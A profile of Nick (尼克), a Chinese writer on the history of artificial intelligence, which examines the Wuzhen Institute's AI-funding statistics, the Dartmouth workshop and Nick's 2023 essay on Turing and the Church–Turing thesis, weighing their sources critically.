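# Nick (尼克), Chinese writer on the history of artificial intelligence: a professional profile

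## Nick's career in computing, industry and the Wuzhen Institute

Nick (尼克) is the pen name of a Chinese author who writes about the history of artificial intelligence and about Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. According to a reader's blog summary, Nick wrote *人工智能简史* (*A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*), a history of the field in Chinese. Nick's essays include *为什么是图灵* ("Why Turing?"), published in 2023 in the Chinese mathematics magazine 数学文化.

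The essay's byline gives only the two characters of the pen name, with no employer or position, so it can't establish where Nick trained or worked. An author note or an interview given under the pen name could, but relying on staff lists or company records would mean guessing who is behind the name. What follows therefore gives no employer, job title or date for Nick's work in computing, research or business, and credits Nick with no company or investment.

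Nick reportedly worked with the Wuzhen Institute (乌镇智库), a Chinese think tank that publishes statistics on the AI industry. Only an author note or interview could show what position they held there, and when. The figures below are the institute's, not Nick's own research.

### The institute's reports on the AI industry

The institute's reports are mostly exercises in counting: how many AI companies exist, how much money they have raised, and how many patents and papers each country produces. Gao (2017), in *AI Financing Is Seven Times Higher in US Than China*, covered a report on investment from 2001 through 2016. Over those years the institute put financing for American AI at $20.7 billion, or 71.8% of the world total. China came second with $2.76 billion. (The headline's "seven times" rounds down a ratio of 7.5.)

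A later report from the institute, which runs to 2018, shows China much closer to the US. According to KrASIA's *Chinese think tank highlights the country's AI strength*, the institute put the money raised by AI companies at $78.5 billion worldwide, with $37.4 billion going to the US and $27.6 billion to China. Compared with the earlier report, China's total had grown tenfold in two years while the US total had not quite doubled, and the ratio between them had fallen from more than seven to one to about 1.4 to one.

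Much of that increase is probably real. The institute counted $15.7 billion raised by Chinese AI companies in 2018, nearly 47% of that year's global financing and more than 93% of Asia's, so that one year accounts for over half of China's running total. But the comparison only works if both reports defined "AI company" the same way. A broader definition in the second report, or a more thorough search for old deals, would also raise the totals, and would raise China's most if the first report had missed more Chinese companies than American ones.

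The 2018 investment came in 262 rounds, averaging about $60 million each. A few very large deals can greatly raise an average, so the total is better evidence of how much capital went into Chinese AI than of how easily a typical company could raise it.

Counts of AI companies depend even more on definitions, such as whether to include firms that merely use AI. According to KrASIA, the institute estimated that there were 15,916 AI companies worldwide, including 4,567 American, 3,341 Chinese and 868 British firms. The institute also counted more than 68,000 AI patents filed in China between 2009 and 2018, though the number of filings is a poor measure of the inventions' quality.

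SHINE's *China and US don't really compete in development of AI* gives the same four company figures and the same $78.5 billion, but credits them to a report from two other bodies, the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development and an AI research center under China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Two teams working separately would not both arrive at 15,916, so the reports almost certainly share a dataset. The second report therefore does not independently confirm the first, and it is unclear whether the institute compiled the data, borrowed it or worked on it jointly with the other two bodies.

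## How Nick came to write the history of artificial intelligence

*A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* covers both the technology and the ideas behind it. According to the reader's blog summary, its topics include the field's origins, neural networks, natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), philosophers and AI, and the theory of computation. Another topic runs from genetic algorithms, which mix and alter candidate solutions and keep the best, to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The book also introduces Turing and John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the modern computer. Nick returned to Turing and computation in the 2023 essay.

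A list of topics can't show why Nick wrote the book, which articles came before it, what editions have been published, what prizes it has won or what reviewers thought of it.

### The Dartmouth workshop

Any history of AI's origins has to cover the Dartmouth workshop, the 1956 summer meeting for which its organizers coined the term "artificial intelligence." The blog's list doesn't show how Nick tells that story or from which sources. Other accounts show what evidence historians have and where it conflicts.

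The economist Zhu Jiaming (朱嘉明, 2026) retold the story in *AI歷史的重要里程碑* ("Important Milestones in the History of AI") for the workshop's seventieth anniversary. In early 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer meeting. That August he signed a proposal with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs. They wanted ten people to work on AI for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every aspect of learning and intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also thought a well-chosen group could make significant progress in one summer on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language.

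Zhu's claim that Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think directly inspired the Dartmouth workshop looks too strong. *The Dartmouth Workshop* (McCarthy, 2006) traces McCarthy's own interest in AI to a symposium at Caltech in September 1948, two years before Turing's paper, where the speakers compared the computer with the brain. McCarthy was writing half a century after the workshop and may have simplified the story, but the account still counts against Zhu's claim. There is better evidence that Turing's earlier work influenced the workshop. According to Zhu, McCarthy and Minsky spent the summer of 1952 working for Shannon, and began to ask whether the Turing machine could serve as a theoretical basis for intelligence.

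The workshop opened on June 18, 1956 and ran for eight weeks. It was much looser than the proposal suggests, with no formal program. Participants took turns leading discussions in a classroom on the top floor of the mathematics department. McCarthy later listed 47 people who had attended, many of them only briefly. The only three who stayed throughout were McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who was working on how a machine could predict the next symbols in a sequence.

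Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the most impressive work, a program called the Logic Theorist. It proved theorems of propositional logic (the logic of "and," "or" and "not") from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The other participants responded coolly, and Newell was unhappy afterward that McCarthy was the one to report on the meeting. Zhu, drawing on Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, calls the program the workshop's most important scientific result and perhaps its only one.

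Other participants brought ideas at earlier stages. Minsky sketched on paper a machine that would prove geometry theorems by using a diagram to find useful intermediate steps. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter built a working version and published it in 1960. Arthur Samuel talked about a checkers program, particularly how to score different kinds of moves. William Ross Ashby led a discussion of the homeostat, an electromechanical device that adjusted itself to changes in its surroundings. The problems Solomonoff saw with it were that it had no memory of its earlier solutions and that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of its parts.

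Solomonoff's remarks survive because Solomonoff took 175 pages of notes during the workshop. The notes are probably better evidence of what people discussed than memoirs by participants who had since become famous, though they reflect Solomonoff's interests. They are also a useful check on the workshop's reputation. Solomonoff thought it hadn't been very inspiring, and that the gains included writing a report, meeting some interesting people and finding out how low the standard of thinking in the field was.

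Zhu is more generous and argues that the discussions nurtured three approaches that have shaped AI ever since. Symbolic AI treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Connectionism uses networks of simple units loosely modeled on neurons. The third approach, which Zhu calls behaviorism, looks for intelligence in a system's interaction with its environment, as in Ashby's homeostat.

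This seems too simple. By Zhu's own account, connectionism goes back to a 1943 model of the neuron, and the workshop helped turn Minsky away from the approach. Solomonoff's later description is more modest and more convincing. He said the meeting brought a subtle shift from neural networks and numerical methods toward symbolic methods, and from general learning systems toward programs for specific problems.

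### Neural networks after Dartmouth

Nick's book also covers neural networks, whose history shows how hard it can be to explain a field's setbacks. Minsky later said that Solomonoff's early work had contributed to the decision to give up modeling neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of a simple kind of network.

A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. It can't compute "exclusive or," which requires a "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. If each input alone is enough to pass the threshold, and the total with neither falls short, then both together will also pass it, and the perceptron will wrongly output "yes."

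A network with more layers can solve the problem. According to Zhu, Minsky and Papert noted that extra layers might overcome the limits they had found, but many readers read the book as an argument against neural networks in general, and research nearly stopped for more than a decade.

It is hard to tell how much of that the book caused. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, died in 1971. The next year, in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill judged the effort to build generally intelligent machines largely a failure. The council cut its funding for AI, and Zhu dates the first "AI winter," a period of scarce money and low confidence, from 1974 to 1980. Given these events, neural network research might have shrunk even if everyone had read *Perceptrons* carefully.

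Neural network research recovered after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which trains networks with several layers by working backward from the error in the output to calculate how to adjust each weight. In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A historian writing in 1980 could reasonably have treated neural networks as a dead end, but after 2012 that work looked like the early history of AI's leading method.

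Samuel's checkers program has gained importance in a similar way. It adjusted its scoring of positions as it played, and Zhu sees in it an early element of the approach that led to reinforcement learning. Developers used reinforcement learning in AlphaGo, which beat a champion Go player in 2016, and now use it to train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers.

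## An example of Nick's history writing: the 2023 essay on Turing

The full title of the 2023 essay, 为什么是图灵？——计算理论的缘起, means "Why Turing? The Origins of the Theory of Computation." In it, Nick explains how mathematicians in the 1930s worked out what it means to compute something, and why Turing's answer became the standard one. The Church–Turing thesis is roughly the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can, and Nick compares its role in computing to that of Newton's laws in mechanics. The physicist Richard Feynman called calculus the language of God, and Nick thinks the Turing machine should now take its place.

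### The Turing machine

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step the machine can change the symbol in that cell and move one cell left or right. Its action depends only on the symbol it reads and on which of a finite number of internal states it is in.

Nick's example is 5 × 3 = 15. In binary, 5 is 101, 3 is 11 and 15 is 1111. The method is ordinary long multiplication: write 101 for the right-hand digit of 11, write it again shifted one place for the left-hand digit (1010), and add the two. On the tape the whole calculation becomes a single row, with one symbol in each cell:

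`101*11=101+1010=1111`

(Nick says the machine uses "*" and "=" as well as 0 and 1. It evidently needs "+" too.)

A machine needs many small steps to get from the left end of that row to the right. To copy 101, it can mark the first digit as done, switch to a state that means "holding a 1," move right to the first empty cell, write the 1 and go back for the next digit. To add, it works from the right-hand end of each number and uses another state to remember whether to carry. Nick's example requires no carrying, because each column of 101 + 1010 contains exactly one 1, but 3 × 3 would require it.

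The number of states stays the same however long the numbers get, because the machine keeps its intermediate results on the tape. That is why the tape has to be unlimited. Corry points out in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers* that a machine of finite size would eventually repeat itself. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then does what that machine would do.

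### Why Nick calls the thesis a consensus

Besides Turing, the logicians Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel also proposed definitions of computing. Church's lambda calculus computes by repeated substitution, while Gödel used recursive functions, which build up a calculation from simpler ones. The three definitions look very different, but Church, Turing and others proved that they cover the same functions.

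That much is a theorem, but the thesis extends the claim to every mechanism anyone might devise. Nick argues that nobody can prove a claim about unknown mechanisms from within a known framework, and therefore calls the thesis a pragmatic consensus, neither a theorem nor a law of physics.

Nick compares the thesis to the textbook definition of a limit. A function approaches a limit if its values stay as close to the limit as anyone demands, provided the input is close enough to a given point. Mathematicians accepted this definition because it fitted their intuition, not because anyone had proved that it captures what "limit" means. Nick thinks they could just as well have called it a thesis.

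Gödel hoped for a firmer argument, a proof from axioms about computation. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich published such a proof in 2008. Nick isn't persuaded, because people would first have to agree on the axioms, and a proof adds nothing if its axioms are less obvious than the Turing machine.

This seems right, and *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contains much the same objection. It also points to a gap in the 2008 proof, which covers functions computed by a certain kind of step-by-step system but doesn't mention the informal idea of calculating by rule that Church wanted to capture. Turing didn't expect a proof either. He wrote of a closely related claim, "Propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof."

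The philosopher Saul Kripke disagreed, arguing in 2013 that a computation is a special kind of deduction. If logicians can write every deduction in standard first-order logic, then the thesis follows from two theorems, one by Gödel and one by Turing. But that condition is another claim about an informal idea, so Kripke's argument also depends on a consensus.

Nick's case is weaker when they offer outsiders a sociological test, by which the thesis must be sound if all the mechanisms that the cleverest people have thought of are equivalent, because clever people can share a mistake. In the 1920s, logicians might have hoped that the "primitive recursive" functions covered everything a person could calculate by rule, but in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function that was not among them.

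Turing had a better argument, which starts from a person calculating with pencil and paper. Such a person can tell apart only so many symbols, take in only so many squares at a glance, and have only a finite number of states of mind that matter to the calculation. A Turing machine can imitate that person step by step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version. Nick writes that everyone's confidence rose because of the appendix to Turing's paper, which proves that Turing's definition is equivalent to Church's. But Gödel, at least, seems to have been persuaded more by the analysis of the person calculating.

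### Devices, people and minds

The thesis has picked up so many meanings that Boker and Dershowitz, in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, set out to put them in order. Nick distinguishes three versions:

1. Every computing device is equivalent to a Turing machine.
2. The computing that people do by following an algorithm is equivalent to what a Turing machine does.
3. Human intelligence is equivalent to the power of a Turing machine.

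Nick says that each version is stronger than the one before, and that the claims about devices and about people following algorithms are equivalent if an algorithm is just a mechanical procedure.

The claim about devices is arguably harder to defend than the claim about people, though. Turing's 1936 analysis dealt with human calculation, and in 1980 Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, separated it from the claim about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an imaginary machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps within two seconds, and could therefore find out whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every case.

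Perhaps nobody could ever build such a machine, but the reason would be physics. The agreement among the definitions of the 1930s doesn't rule it out, because they defined what a person can calculate by following rules. Nick partly answers this by arguing that even if someone found a biological process more powerful than the Turing machine, the Turing machine would still be the most powerful *mechanical* computing device. But this protects the thesis only by excluding anything that might refute it from the definition of "mechanical".

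Gödel accepted Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure as "both correct and unique." The definition covers people following algorithms and, on Nick's reading, devices, which he takes to be things that carry out mechanical procedures. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 had shown that a particular formal system, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute some statements of arithmetic. Turing's work let Gödel define a formal system as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas, and so extend the result to every consistent system with enough arithmetic in it.

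Gödel didn't accept that all thinking is mechanical. Turing had assumed a finite number of states of mind, and Gödel objected that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing," so the number might grow without limit. This is a better objection to the claim about intelligence than to the claim about algorithms, because someone multiplying by rote doesn't need new states of mind. Nick reports that, for Gödel, whether some mental processes are beyond any algorithm has no bearing on whether Turing defined "mechanical" correctly. *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020) similarly describes Turing machines as capturing the procedures people can carry out without using their higher cognitive abilities, though what those abilities add is still an open question.

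Nick thinks that accepting the claim about intelligence means accepting that people are machines, and calls this the ultimate philosophical question of AI. The reasoning is that if a Turing machine could match everything human intelligence does, nothing in intelligence would require more than mechanism. This is a little hasty, because a machine might match what people achieve while working in a completely different way. People might also be physical machines of a kind that no Turing machine can imitate, in which case the claim about intelligence would be false even though people are machines.

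### The cost of simulation

Nick also discusses a stronger thesis, which concerns how fast machines can compute as well as what they can compute. Under this thesis, all computing devices can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in running time. In the computer scientist Andrew Yao's 2003 version, if some device solves a problem in time T, a Turing machine can solve it in time T^k, where k is a fixed number for that problem. Polynomial growth is much slower than exponential growth. For an input of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

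Quantum computing is the obvious challenge. Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that breaks a number into its prime factors in polynomial time, and nobody knows an ordinary algorithm that can do the same. Booker's chapter *Turing and the Primes*, which Nick cites, reports that a good desktop computer at the time could factor any 100-digit number in about a day, but that factoring a general 230-digit number took a lot of time and money.

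Nick writes that the challenge will succeed if someone proves that ordinary computers can't factor numbers in polynomial time, which nobody has done. It also depends on whether people can build quantum computers large enough to run Shor's algorithm on big numbers. Nick also cites Yao's argument, which they find clever, that the stronger thesis might fail even without quantum mechanics, because there may be no polynomial-time way to predict how several bodies move under one another's gravity.

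As Nick says, none of this would affect the original thesis. An ordinary computer can factor any number by trying one divisor after another, though it might not finish in time to be useful.

### Did the Riemann hypothesis lead to the Turing machine?

Nick's boldest historical claim is that the Turing machine was a by-product of Turing's work on the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the zeta function. For real numbers s greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and Riemann extended it to complex numbers. The conjecture is that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones on the real line, have real part 1/2.

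The guess matters because the zeros determine how well a simple formula predicts the number of primes. Up to a million, the formula gives 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. One zero in the wrong place would refute the hypothesis. Turing hoped to find one, but a proof in November 2026 established that none exists.

Nick's source is the obituary of Turing that Gandy wrote for *Nature* in 1954. In Nick's summary, Turing became interested in calculating the zeros during the first year of a fellowship at King's College, Cambridge, and this led to the idea of building a machine. The earliest zeta machine Turing designed was an analog device, but Nick doesn't know whether it is the one Gandy meant.

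If it is, the dates contradict the by-product story, because Corry puts the design of that machine in 1939, three years after Turing's paper on computable numbers. It was also far from a universal machine, since Turing couldn't think of any use for it unrelated to the zeta function. He borrowed its principle from a tide predictor in Liverpool, in which a thin nickel tape ran over a set of pulley wheels and added up their movements. When the war stopped the project, Turing had apparently cut most of the gears, according to Booker.

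Gandy may have had something earlier in mind. Turing became interested in the hypothesis soon after arriving at King's in 1931, and the fellowship began in 1935, so Turing could well have been thinking about calculating the zeros mechanically while working on the 1936 paper. The paper also proves that a Turing machine can calculate the zeros of another family of functions, the Bessel functions. That proof is suggestive, but Turing used it as one of several examples of how much the machine could compute, so it is weak evidence of where the idea for the machine came from.

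Better evidence supports another origin. In the spring of 1935 Turing attended lectures on the foundations of mathematics by Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician. The lectures covered David Hilbert's decision problem, which is to find a method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. In an interview some four decades later, Newman said of Turing's work, "I believe it all started because he attended a lecture of mine." He remembered explaining a constructive process as a purely mechanical one, and perhaps even saying that a machine could do it.

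This is Newman's recollection of his own influence, and he hedged it. But it fits his earlier interests, since in 1923 he had published a paper that proposed a "symbolic machine" for producing numbers and considered how to tell whether a process ever stops. It also fits Turing's paper, which names the decision problem in its title. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing stated the problem both in terms of a general mechanical process and in terms of a machine.

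The Times obituary, *Alan Turing*, from the same year as Gandy's, also explains the machine as Turing's way of making the idea of a "definite process" exact, and doesn't mention the zeta function. But Corry attributes its account of the universal machine to Newman, so the obituary isn't independent support.

On balance, "by-product" is too strong. The zeta function may have given Turing a taste for mechanical calculation, but the decision problem explains why anyone would need an exact definition of a mechanical process. A page after the by-product claim, Nick also describes Newman's lectures and says that Turing came to understand, through talking with Newman, that Hilbert was asking for a mechanical process. Nick doesn't try to reconcile the two accounts.

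### How Nick handles sources

Nick's footnotes cite research papers by Yao and by Dershowitz and Gurevich, Turing's own papers, and a biography by Dermot Turing, which supplies some of the best detail. Church published a solution to the decision problem first, and it reached Newman after he had read Turing's draft. Turing was disappointed and a little anxious, and wrote to his mother that Newman thought the method different enough to publish. Nick sensibly judges that the delay helped Turing, who used it to study Church's system and add the appendix.

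Nick is less careful with some of the technical history. He correctly reports that in 1949 Turing and colleagues used a computer at Manchester to look for new Mersenne primes, which are primes of the form 2ⁿ − 1, and found none. They stopped at n = 433, and the next one is at n = 521. But Nick writes that all current algorithms for calculating the zeta function's zeros derive from Turing's. Booker, whom Nick cites in the same passage, describes a smaller contribution, a way to check that a search hasn't missed any zeros. Turing compared the number of zeros found with the number given by a smooth formula. The difference should average out at about zero, so if it starts to hover around −2, the search has missed a pair. Later calculations still use this check, but in the 1980s Andrew Odlyzko and Arnold Schönhage devised a much faster way to compute many of the function's values.

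Nick makes a more serious slip about the decision problem. He writes that Gödel settled it in the negative two years after Hilbert's 1928 lecture in Bologna, and that this awakened Newman's interest in logic. Gödel's incompleteness result showed that some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, but it left open whether there was a method for determining which formulas are provable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilbert and Paul Bernays still assumed in 1934 that such a method existed. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that it does not. Newman's 1923 paper also shows an interest in the foundations of mathematics well before Gödel's result.
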